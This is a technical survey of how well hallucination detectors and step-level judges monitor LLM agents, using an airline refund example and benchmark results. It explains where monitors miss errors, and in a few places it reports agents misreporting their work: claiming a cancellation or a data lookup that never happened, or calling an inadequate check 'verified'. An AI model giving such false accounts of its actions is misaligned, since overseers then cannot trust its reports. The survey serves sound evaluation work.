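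If the question is factual, a token-level detector modelled on LettuceDetect checks the reply and flags spans such as "1950" and "500 meters". This takes about 125 ms with 4,000 tokens of context and 365 ms with 16,000. An entailment classifier then compares each flagged span with the evidence. It marks a contradiction as severe and an unsupported span as less severe, and it drops the flag if the evidence supports the span. The operator can attach a hidden warning for other software to read, show a warning to the user, block the reply or only log the result.

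The whole process typically adds 76 ms, a short delay for a reply that takes 5 to 30 seconds to write. The 76 ms figure implies that most contexts are well under 4,000 tokens.

Accuracy is a bigger problem than speed. On its own, the token-level detector misses nearly half of hallucinations, and about a third of its flags are wrong. The entailment classifier can remove wrong flags, but it checks only flagged spans and can't recover a missed hallucination, so HaluGate as a whole must miss at least as many. vLLM gives no score for the combined system.

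Missed hallucinations also limit automatic repair. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), human annotators found hallucinations in 80.8% of the answers that a detector selected for repair. But the detector missed another 203 hallucinated answers, so the repair step never reached them.

### Matching detectors to kinds of error

Agreement between answers, activations and external evidence each expose different errors. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, a paper from September 2026, divide hallucinations into four kinds and argue for a suitable detector for each:

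- **Missing knowledge.** The model hasn't learned the answer, so its answers and activations vary. Methods based on disagreement or activations suit this best, and evidence helps if it is available.
- **Wrong knowledge.** The model has learned something false and may repeat it confidently. External evidence is the most direct check.
- **Distraction.** The model knows the answer, but something in the question steers it to another one. Removing influential words and watching how the model's preference changes can reveal this.
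- **Unstable reasoning.** The model could follow several lines of reasoning, and small changes alter the result. Disagreement and activations are again the best clues.

In one example of distraction, the model must decide whether a musician is Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. The clues are that the musician recorded for Warner Bros. and was not associated with the All-Stars. Clapton was, so the answer is Stewart, but the model picks Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that the model links Warner Bros. more strongly with Clapton than with Stewart. Their detector removes such keywords and needs white-box access.

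The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B. The questions cover scientists (ScientistQA), trivia (TriviaQA), school maths (GSM8K) and passages that require some calculation (DROP).

| Method | ScientistQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing keywords | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Activations (best of three methods) | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Repeated answers (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
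| Evidence, one answer (MiniCheck) | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Evidence, contrasting two answers (MiniCheck) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Checking claims against evidence worked almost perfectly on ScientistQA, where MiniCheck had full profiles of the scientists and could compare two candidate answers. An airline usually has only the agent's one answer, so 0.81 is the more relevant figure. On the maths problems, checking against evidence did little better than guessing.

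These scores don't show that checking against evidence works best on errors caused by wrong knowledge. Tong and colleagues attribute only 5% of the errors on ScientistQA to wrong knowledge, compared with 48% on TriviaQA, where removing keywords did better than evidence. But MiniCheck had the full profiles only on ScientistQA, so the difference may reflect the quality of the evidence more than the kind of error. The paper doesn't score the detectors separately on each kind of error, so its case for evidence rests on the reasonable argument that a confident, consistent error gives the other methods little to detect.

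Combining methods helped somewhat. On the maths problems, adding activations or disagreement to keyword removal gave an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.81 for the best single method.

### How accurate are current checkers?

LLM-AggreFact, a widely used benchmark, contains 29,320 test claims from 11 datasets, each with a source document and a human label. Its leaderboard ranks checkers by

balanced accuracy = ½ × (recall + 1 − false-alarm rate)

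so guessing scores 50% however rare unsupported claims are. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck at 77.4%. By November 15, 2026, the best published score had risen only to about 79.5%. GauntletScore, which combines three commercial models and which Hobbs and Hinson sell, also scored 79.5%. It caught 77% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 18% of supported ones. One of its three models, used alone, caught 67% and wrongly flagged 11%.

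Checkers with the same balanced accuracy can make opposite mistakes. Liu and colleagues found this on 2,675 responses from RAGTruth:

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Missed hallucinations | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% |
| jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| Perplexity's decision model | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% |

An airline that shows warnings directly to customers might choose Perplexity's model, since customers would learn to ignore warnings that were often false. If staff review each flag first, gpt-6-sol may be better. But its stated confidence is a poor guide to which verdicts need review, because across five kinds of hallucination, it made 69% of its errors with at least 90% confidence. Having a second decision model review the cases where Perplexity's model had the lowest confidence raised balanced accuracy to 84.6%, at a few per cent of gpt-6-sol's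 cost.

Judges can also be too strict. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight LLM judges on a long report with citations and planted errors. One planted error describes a Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. The judges rejected about 86% of the subtlest planted errors and nearly all of the most obvious, but they also rejected 18% to 47% of the citations that did support their claims. The test used a single report, and errors that models make on their own may be harder to spot than planted ones.

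Splitting a text into claims can help with long documents, where one wrong detail is easy to miss. GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries of full-length news articles, while one of its models caught 21 when it read each summary as a whole. But GauntletScore passed only 71% of supported claims from Wikipedia, while the same model passed 88%. GauntletScore often rejected fair paraphrases or claims with a trivial missing detail.

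### Cases on which detectors disagree

Average scores include many easy cases. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a harder test that uses human-labeled summaries on which popular detectors disagreed. Most of the detectors tested had balanced accuracy close to 50%, and the best reached 58%.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, left out the borderline cases and tested newer judges. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, at 68.8%. Its score rose to 84.0% when it was also shown nine other summaries of the same article, with people's notes on what was wrong in each. Most operators don't have such notes for every document, but an airline might be able to collect them, since its customers keep asking about the same few policies. Tamber and colleagues noticed that some labels were wrong, so some of the remaining errors may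 be in the labels.

The judges in these tests are now old, but disagreement between judges is still a useful warning. When Leung and colleagues used six judges to help label their report, the judges split on 115 decisions about factual support. A person then settled each one, and no single judge matched those decisions more than 67% of the time. An operator that runs two judges could send staff the replies the judges disagree on.

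### False sources and missing evidence

A groundedness checker tests only whether a reply agrees with the source, so it can flag a correct reply or pass an outdated one. In an example from Bao and colleagues, the source passage says that water has a smell, so a summary that correctly describes water as odourless counts as a hallucination. Alansari and Luqman likewise conclude that evidence-based detection is extremely sensitive to the quality of the external source. The airline has to remove old policies from its document store, because the checker can't detect that they are out of date.

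When the search finds nothing, HaluGate marks a factual reply as unverified instead of letting it pass as sound. This doesn't show whether the reply is false, but the airline can track how often it happens and add the missing documents. A search that returns the wrong document is harder to handle. If the checker compares a correct answer about refunds with the baggage rules, it will probably flag the answer.

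A judge can also check claims without a source, using what it learned in training. Used this way, gpt-6-sol detected responses that contradicted well-known facts with a balanced accuracy of 81.6%. But a judge's training is unlikely to have covered a particular airline's cancellation deadline, and the judge may make the same factual errors as the agent.

### True statements that the source doesn't contain

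Agents often add correct background that isn't in the source document, such as the name of a city's main airport. Bao and colleagues call such additions benign hallucinations if common knowledge or logic supports them. In about 21% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries in FaithBench, the worst fault was a benign addition.

Checkers handle benign faults inconsistently. Even with the annotated examples, Tamber and colleagues' best judge flagged 34 of 84 summaries whose worst fault was benign. Whether those flags count as false alarms depends on the operator. A hospital may want every sentence to come from the patient's record, while an airline may accept a correct airport name that wasn't in the source.

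The airline could cut false alarms by blocking only claims that contradict its policy and allowing those that merely lack support. But then the agent could promise the 10% voucher, because nothing in the policy contradicts it. A better rule might be to require support for any claim about money, deadlines or eligibility, and to allow unsupported background information.

### Omissions

A reply that leaves out the airport-desk exception can still pass every check, because an omission contains no words to flag. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) notes that early methods for evaluating long answers mostly checked the facts in the answer and neglected the missing ones. One of its remedies is to write questions about the source's content, answer them from both the source and the reply, and compare the answers.

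*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) changes the source instead. Suppose the tester edits the policy so that the exception covers fares bought by phone. The model should then assign a much lower probability to a reply that mentions the airport desk, and almost the same probability as before to a reply with no exception. On 80 matched pairs of summaries, the method separated summaries that covered a fact from those that omitted it with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. It needs token probabilities, and someone has to choose which facts to test.

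*OmitEHR* (Lin and Welch, 2026) trained a model to identify which facts matter, using summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common. The model learned which sentences from a patient's notes clinicians tend to include, and it lists those missing from a new summary. Evaluations in this field have found omissions to be the most common failure. Each check takes 18 to 20 seconds and costs $0.03 to $0.13, which may suit a hospital record but is too slow for a live chat. The airline could still learn from its staff's past replies which exceptions they usually mention and check a sample of the agent's replies overnight.

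### Errors between supported claims

An answer can be false overall even when each statement in it is true. For instance, an airline may require passengers to apply for a bereavement fare, wait for approval and then travel. An agent that lists travel first misleads the passenger, even though all three steps are in the policy.

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) rewrote summaries of books and television episodes so that the same events appeared in a misleading order, then tested whether evaluators could detect the change. In one example, a man is violent before a break-up, but the altered version makes his violence look like a response to what the woman did afterwards. Methods that check facts or sentences separately had AUROCs between 0.50 (chance) and 0.57. GPT-4o mini, reading the whole text, reached 0.64, the best result of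 any evaluator they tried, but they didn't test any large commercial model.

Their own method, DoveScore, checks the order of events as well as each fact, and beat the other claim-by-claim methods by more than 8%. But claims can depend on each other in ways other than order. For example, a reply may list a passenger's three vouchers correctly but add them up wrongly. To catch that error, the airline needs a program that recalculates the total.

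## Can a monitor find the step at which an agent went wrong?

An agent's reply comes at the end of a chain of plans, tool calls and notes, and a mistake anywhere in the chain can make the reply false. The agent may plan around a rule that doesn't exist, send a tool the wrong booking number, misread what a tool returned, or rely on a wrong note that it saved earlier. It then treats the mistake as fact in later steps. A monitor that reads only the reply may miss the mistake, and if it raises an alarm, the alarm doesn't show the operator which step to fix.

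### An error at step 3

Suppose a passenger asks the airline's agent on Tuesday afternoon whether a flight can still be cancelled for a full refund.

| Step | What the agent does | Tool result | What the agent writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plans | – | Find the booking, the fare rules and the deadline |
| 2 | Looks up the booking | Saver fare, booked Monday 10:00 | Saver fare, booked Monday 10:00 |
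| 3 | Looks up the fare rules | Full refund: 24 hours. Name change: 48 hours | Full refund within 48 hours |
| 4 | Calculates the deadline | Wednesday 10:00 | Deadline is Wednesday 10:00 |
| 5 | Checks the time | Tuesday 15:00 | 19 hours left |
| 6 | Looks up the price | €180 | Refund would be €180 |
| 7 | Saves a note | Saved | Full refund until Wednesday 10:00 |
| 8 | Replies | – | "You can cancel for a full refund of €180 until 10:00 on Wednesday." |

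The refund period had ended five hours before the passenger asked. A judge given only the question and the reply would find no sign of an error in the clear, specific answer. Regenerating the reply from the same notes would probably give the same deadline every time. A groundedness checker comparing the reply with the saved note would also pass it. With the raw tool results, the checker could catch the error, but only by adding the 24 hours from step 3 to the booking time from step 2.

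A step check compares what the agent wrote at each step with the information it had at that point. It should fail step 3, where the tool result gives 24 hours and the agent wrote 48. Steps 4 to 8 follow correctly from that mistake. The operator learns that the agent misread the fare rules but did the arithmetic correctly, and a check that runs during the session could stop the agent before it replies.

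### Judging the reply and judging the steps

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) used a script to produce correct runs on a simulated customer-support desk, then planted one fault in each of 300 copies, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six types of fault left the reply unchanged.

A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of those faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often, because the text it read was identical in both cases. When the same model read every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 fault-free runs.

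Checking the steps doesn't replace checking the reply, though. In another 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure but its reply contained an invented promise, and the step judge caught only nine. Eight of those nine replies contained the same sentence, an apology that offered a voucher. In one run that the judge passed, the reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription, which no tool result mentioned.

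The step judge also did worse on a real agent. In 60 runs by an agent built on the same Qwen model, it flagged 6 of the 13 runs that broke a rule or ended wrongly, and 4 of the other 47. A smaller Llama model was useless as a step judge because it flagged 397 of the 400 scripted runs.

### AgentHallu

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) tested judges on errors that agents had made on their own. The researchers ran seven agent frameworks, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on questions about general knowledge, science, maths, everyday assistance and tool use. The benchmark has 693 trajectories, averaging 7.6 steps, and 443 of them contain a hallucination.

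Ten annotators marked the responsible step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the final answer right. They also sorted the errors into five categories, most of which have subcategories:

- **Planning.** The agent builds a false fact into its plan or divides the task badly.
- **Retrieval.** It searches for the wrong thing, finds wrong material or misrepresents what it found.
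- **Reasoning.** It draws a wrong conclusion or makes a mistake in a calculation.
- **Human interaction.** The user supplies false information, which spreads through the run.
- **Tool use.** The agent leaves out a necessary call, makes an unnecessary one, gives wrong arguments, or runs calls at the same time that conflict.

The misreading at step 3 would probably count as a retrieval error, since the tool-use category covers only the calls themselves.

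Thirteen models then read each question and the whole trajectory, decided whether the trajectory contained a hallucination and, if so, named the responsible step. GPT-5 was the best at detecting hallucinations, with an accuracy of 70.6%. The five proprietary models averaged 67.7% and the eight open-weight models 47.7%. These are poor results, because answering "yes" every time would have given an accuracy of 64%.

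Naming the step at which the agent went wrong was harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right step in 41.1% of the hallucinated trajectories, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. The table shows the judges' accuracy for each category of error.

| Category | Trajectories | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proprietary average | Open-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 67 | 25.4% | 26.9% | 5.8% |
| Retrieval | 82 | 45.1% | 34.6% | 11.0% |
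| Reasoning | 118 | 64.4% | 54.9% | 13.9% |
| Human interaction | 73 | 50.7% | 47.9% | 17.0% |
| Tool use | 103 | 14.6% | 11.6% | 6.3% |
| All | 443 | 41.1% | 35.7% | 10.9% |

Tool use was the hardest category for the proprietary models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, at 19.4%, while GPT-5 scored 4.9%, below the 7.2% for random guessing. Liu and colleagues suggest that judges struggle to work out what state the tools and data are in after each call. A missing call may also be hard to spot because there is no text to point to.

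Longer runs were harder too. GPT-5 named the right step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps and 23.9% of runs with at least 11. Giving it the run one step at a time and stopping at the first error it found raised its overall accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7%, the highest in the study, but used 3.4 times as many tokens.

Judges would probably do better on ordinary traffic, because Liu and colleagues removed every run on which four models, all among the 13 judges, gave the same verdict and named the same step. That would have removed many easy cases. Human annotators also found the responsible step hard to identify. They initially agreed on it in 77.9% of cases, although they agreed 98.9% of the time on whether there was a hallucination.

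### Do newer judges do better?

The judges in AgentHallu date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have had similar trouble on another benchmark. *CatchBench* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 126 failed runs from Who&When, a benchmark of multi-agent systems. Eight of the models identified the right step in 33% to 45% of runs.

Scores are higher when researchers plant the errors. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), GPT-4.1 found the planted step in 58.8% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2%. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered one step in real trajectories and updated the later steps to match. On the English trajectories, Gemini 3.1 Pro named the right step in 76% of the faulty runs it had already flagged. That figure isn't comparable with AgentHallu's 41%, which counts every faulty run.

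GPT-5.4 was the best judge that Qiu and colleagues tested in English at deciding whether a run contained an error, scoring 72.4% where guessing would score 50%. Planning errors were the hardest to find, and tool-call errors were no harder to find than misread results. AgentHallu's ranking of error categories may therefore depend on which tool errors it includes. The best judges also differ between the two benchmarks. Across 14 models, accuracy on the planted English errors had a correlation of only 0.17 with accuracy on AgentHallu, though the correlation for recall was 0.87.

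A judge's accuracy also depends on what the operator has logged. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed runs with every input and output of each system component. The judge named the right step in 30.3% of runs when it had this full record, and in about 17% when it lacked the inputs and the description of the system. The airline should therefore store the full prompt and tool results for every step, as well as what the agent wrote.

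The judge that scored 30.3% was also given the correct answer to the task, which a live monitor usually doesn't have. Without that answer, its accuracy was 26.1%. Letting the judge rerun the system from a suspected step raised accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

When judges are wrong, they tend to name a step that comes too late. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, most wrong guesses came after the planted error, by a median of eight steps. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong with the flagged step should therefore check the earlier ones.

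### When the position gives the answer away

A judge can score well just because errors tend to fall in the same place. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), which covers agents doing scientific research, 68.1% of first errors were at the first step, so a rule that always names the first step would score 68.1%. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* found that errors were mostly at the last step in three sets of airline and retail runs, where most failing agents had given up. Always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, more often than any method tested.

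On a set of 126 Who&When runs, the best fixed rule scored only 16%, so the 33% to 45% in *CatchBench* reflects some skill. Liu and colleagues compared their judges only with random guessing, so it isn't clear how well a fixed rule would do on AgentHallu.

Some failures don't have a single responsible step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* replayed 596 failed runs and found a step that made the goal unreachable in only 11.1% of them. In the rest, the agent stopped while it could still have succeeded. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that several steps can reasonably be blamed for the same failure. For example, if the airline had a second agent whose job was to verify refund deadlines, Chen and colleagues would blame the step where that agent missed the error, not step 3.

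### What fixed rules can settle

A short program can settle many questions about tool calls without a judge.

| Question | What the program compares |
|---|---|
| Does the tool exist? | The tool's name with the list of available tools |
| Do the arguments fit? | The arguments with the tool's schema, which lists the required fields and their types |
| Did the agent invent a booking number? | The number with the user's messages and earlier tool results |
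| Did the agent do what it says it did? | The claimed action with the log of calls |
| Did it report the result correctly? | The reported value with the same field in the log |

These errors occur in practice. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) cites a bug report about a model that claimed to have data without calling the tool for it. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 9,595 false tool calls by coding agents and found that more than 85% rested on wrong assumptions about files or about names in Python code. A program can check both kinds of assumption before the call runs. That would save time, since agents that recovered from such an error used a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens before recovering.

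A simple rule can miss the error in the refund example. The tool exists, the arguments are valid, and the number 48 appears in the tool result, so a rule that only searched the log for "48" would pass the agent's note. Comparing the agent's refund period with the refund field would catch the error, but only if the agent recorded that period in a fixed format.

Mohammadi also tested eight fixed rules on the support desk. They caught every fault of four types and raised no false alarms on the fault-free runs. They missed all the invented promises and all the runs where the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy. Another rule, which required the agent to use its tools in a set order, caught those repeat lookups. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 real-agent runs that had passed the other checks, so strict rules about order may cause many false alarms.

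Other questions need judgement, such as whether a tool suits the request or whether its result means what the agent claims. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool that didn't check whether the locations in the evidence were plausible, then reported that the timestamps were verified and "in full alignment". The log would show a genuine, successful call. Omissions also need judgement. *ToolHACE* (2026) counts an answer as faulty if it leaves out information the tool returned. A program can list the missing fields, but someone has to decide which ones the customer needed.

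### Detecting false calls from activations

An operator with white-box access can also look for false tool calls in the model's activations. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained a probe for each of three models, using the activations at the function name, the arguments and the end of the call. Each probe scores a call before it runs. The tasks were mostly calculations, such as loan payments, and a call counted as false if it didn't match a reference call. The table's last column shows the accuracy of a monitor that never raises an alarm.

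| Model | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy with no alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 86% | 86% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 71% | 73% | 57% |
| Qwen 7B | 62% | 34% | 74% | 83% |

The probe with the paper's headline accuracy of 86% missed almost half of the false calls. For Qwen, the probe was less accurate than having no monitor, and about two-thirds of its alarms were false. Having GPT-OSS-20B generate each call three times and comparing the results worked better. It caught 79% of the false calls and raised almost no false alarms. This method takes more computation, but it is safe as long as the software doesn't run the extra calls.

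The probe's recall of 53% to 62% is much higher than the 11.6% for tool-use errors in AgentHallu, but the probe had an easier task. It scored one call at a time, usually with one correct answer, while AgentHallu's judges had to find the first wrong step in a whole run. Some of AgentHallu's tool errors are missing calls, which the probe couldn't detect because it can only score calls that were made.

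## What do reported accuracy and false-alarm rates mean in production?

The share of a detector's alarms that are real depends on its recall, its false-alarm rate and the base rate, which is how common false answers are in the traffic. Researchers often test detectors on sets where at least half the answers are false, while an airline's agent may be wrong a few times in a hundred.

Suppose the agent gives 10,000 answers a week. The table shows how the detector in the opening example, with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, would do at different base rates.

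| False answers | Caught | Missed | Sound answers flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 5% | 400 | 100 | 950 | 30% |
| 1% | 80 | 20 | 990 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 2 | 999 | 0.8% |

When false answers fall from 5% to 1%, staff find a fifth as many errors but still have 1,070 alarms to check instead of 1,350. The relationship is easiest to see with odds:

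odds that an alarm is real = (false answers / sound answers) × (recall / false-alarm rate)

For this detector, recall divided by the false-alarm rate is 8, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a real problem by 8. At a base rate of 1%, the odds rise from 1:99 to 8:99. Perfect recall would raise the multiplier only to 10, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 80. At this base rate, half the alarms would be real if the false-alarm rate were about 0.8%.

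Few of the detectors described so far come close. On RAGTruth, gpt-6-sol wrongly flagged 28.8% of sound responses, and Perplexity's decision model wrongly flagged 3.2%. If those rates held in traffic with 5% false answers, 15% of gpt-6-sol's alarms and 53% of the Perplexity model's would be real. With 1% false answers, those shares would fall to 3% and 18%.

### How often do current models make false statements?

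Published hallucination rates are a poor substitute for an operator's own base rate, because they measure different things on different questions. For example, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate in November on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions from the company Artificial Analysis. That comparison included only models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

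*Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) explains that the benchmark's rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to those instead of admitting that it didn't know. If the November version uses the same definition, a model that gets 45% of the questions right and has a rate of 4.2% gives false answers to about 2.3% of all questions, not 4.2%.

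In June, the rates were 28% for GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 86% for GPT-5.5. A model with a higher rate may still give fewer false answers overall if it answers more questions correctly.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. The test measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings. OpenAI chose these conversations because they are prone to hallucination, and it expects the error rates to be much higher than in production. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes a section on user-flagged cases for the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra.

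Choosing questions this way can also exaggerate progress. If two models are equally accurate but make mistakes on different questions, a test built from one model's mistakes will make the other look much better. OpenAI's set draws on its earlier models in general, so it isn't clear how much this favours Astra over Sol.

Hallucination rates are lower when researchers don't deliberately pick questions that models have gotten wrong before. OpenAI tested five of its 2025 models with web browsing on and measured average hallucination rates between 0.6% and 5.7% on three sets of factual prompts.

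The base rate also depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per reply. If 1% of an agent's claims are false and errors are independent, a reply with ten claims contains at least one error almost 10% of the time. Operators should therefore not combine a per-claim base rate with a per-reply false-alarm rate.

The base rate can change while the detector stays the same. If the airline moves to a model that halves false answers from 5% to 2.5%, the share of alarms that are real drops from 30% to 17%. Recall may drop too, because newer models' remaining errors seem more likely to be repeated, and detectors based on disagreement miss repeated errors. Changing the prompt can also lower the base rate. *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) cites a First Page Sage study which found that a single instruction to flag uncertainty reduced hallucinations by 26.9%.

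Total errors can rise even when the error rate per answer falls. Voss cites a public tracker that had identified 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. More use or better detection could produce this rise even while models improve.

The airline can estimate its own base rate by having people check a random sample of answers. If they find 10 false answers in 500, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 3.7%. An automatic checker is worse for measuring low rates because its false alarms get counted as false answers. A checker that wrongly flags 3% of sound answers would give a hallucination rate of 3% for an agent that made no mistakes.

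### Why the AUROC doesn't settle the matter

AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors across test sets. But detectors with similar AUROCs can perform very differently at low false-alarm rates.

Suppose two detectors read the same 500 false answers and 9,500 sound ones. Detector A gives 70% of the false answers a higher score than any sound answer, but can't distinguish the rest from sound ones. Detector B gives 70% of the sound answers a lower score than any false answer, but can't distinguish the rest from false ones. Each has an AUROC of

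0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, when each detector flags 95 sound answers, detector A catches about 350 false answers and detector B catches about 17. Detector B could still be useful for confirming sound answers, since it can clear 6,650 of them without clearing any false ones.

Real detectors can behave like detector B. Final-layer entropy had an AUROC of about 0.7 on confident errors, but it caught only 5% to 8% of them when limited to flagging at most 3% of correct answers. Random flagging at the same rate would have caught 3%.

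Recall at a fixed low false-alarm rate is therefore more informative, but researchers don't report it consistently. Pawar et al. and Obeso et al. report it, while many other studies give only the AUROC, sometimes with the area under the precision-recall curve. The latter reflects the test set's base rate, not the operator's.

Small test sets also make reported false-alarm rates imprecise. In a test with 200 sound answers, a 1% false-alarm rate means that two were wrongly flagged, so a single unusual answer can move the rate to 0.5% or 1.5%. An operator comparing products should ask for recall at the false-alarm rate it can tolerate, and for the number of sound answers used to measure that rate.

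### Choosing a threshold

The right threshold depends on the cost of checking an alarm relative to the cost of a missed error. Suppose a staff member's check costs the airline €2, and a false promise that reaches a customer costs it €100 on average. In the example with 1% false answers, checking all 1,070 alarms costs €2,140 and catches 80 errors that would have cost €8,000. The detector is worth using even though more than nine in ten alarms are false. Staff check about 13 alarms to find one error, whereas without the detector they would have to read about 100 random answers.

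If an alarm instead blocked the reply, the 990 customers whose answers were sound would have to wait for a person. If each delay cost the airline €10 in lost bookings, the detector would lose money.

These averages don't show the effect of a small change in the threshold. Lowering the threshold flags answers with lower scores than those already flagged, so a smaller share of the new alarms are real. If a check costs €2 and an error costs €100, the airline should keep lowering the threshold only as long as at least one in 50 of the added alarms is real. If its staff can check only 200 answers a week, they should check the 200 with the highest scores.

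An operator can set the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate by using answers that people have confirmed as sound. For a rate of 1%, it scores 1,000 such answers and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. Because of chance, the true rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. The calculation also assumes that future sound answers will resemble the 1,000, which may stop being true when customers start asking about a new route.

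Combining detectors raises the false-alarm rate if an alarm from any of them counts. For example, three independent detectors that each wrongly flag 5% of sound answers will together flag about 14%. This is known as the multiple-testing problem. A simple correction is to divide the 5% target for the combined rate by the number of detectors, which gives each a false-alarm rate of about 1.7%. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) treats hallucination detection as a hypothesis test and proposes a method based on ideas from multiple testing.

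### When the test labels are wrong

Recall and false-alarm rates are only as accurate as the labels used to calculate them. Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so many researchers have used the word-overlap measure ROUGE to compare each answer with a reference answer. If the overlap is below a threshold, often 0.3, they label the answer a hallucination.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested how far this affects detectors' scores. Three people judged 200 answers from Mistral 7B, a sample chosen to include many cases where ROUGE and an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, disagreed. Both methods flagged 96% of the answers the people judged wrong, but the people agreed with only 40% of ROUGE's flags, compared with 74% of the LLM judge's. That gap would probably be smaller in a random sample.

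Janiak and colleagues then scored the same detectors on three sets of questions, using both kinds of label. The table shows the average AUROC for four of the detectors. Perplexity measures how improbable an answer's tokens are on average. EigenScore compares the activations behind several answers, and effective rank measures how varied activations are.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE | Llama 3.1 8B, judge | Mistral 7B, ROUGE | Mistral 7B, judge |
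|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

EigenScore looked better than semantic entropy on both models with ROUGE labels, but worse on both with the judge's labels. The largest drop was in perplexity's AUROC, which fell from 0.852 to 0.584 on one set of Mistral's answers. The paper reports this as a 45.9% fall because it divides the difference by the lower score. Relative to the starting score, the fall is 31%.

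Perplexity and semantic entropy did slightly better on Llama with the judge's labels, so word overlap doesn't inflate every result. The discrepancies mostly shrank when the prompt included five examples of the expected answer format, so part of the problem was that correct answers in an unexpected format shared too few words with the reference.

Answer length explains much of the rest. Answers of more than 100 tokens always fell below the ROUGE threshold, even when they were correct. EigenScore was correlated with answer length, at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so when it flagged long answers that ROUGE had wrongly labelled false, those flags counted as correct detections. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers added no information but raised one AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964.

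Answer length also helps identify wrong answers, which tended to be longer. With the judge's labels and example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 on Llama and 0.71 on Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Vendors of more complicated detectors should show that their products outperform this simple measure.

Janiak and colleagues tested four other automatic measures, including BERTScore, which compares meanings as well as words. All four had a lower AUROC against the judge's labels than ROUGE did. The judge's labels have faults too. In the human study, about a quarter of the answers that the judge called false were acceptable, and the researchers counted refusals as hallucinations.

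Random labelling mistakes usually make a detector look worse than it is, while mistakes that correlate with something the detector also responds to, such as answer length, make it look better. Even a low rate of random mistakes can distort the results when false answers are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 answers are false and the labels wrongly mark 2% of the correct ones as false. A perfect detector would flag the 100 false answers but not the 198 mislabelled ones, so its measured recall would be 34%.

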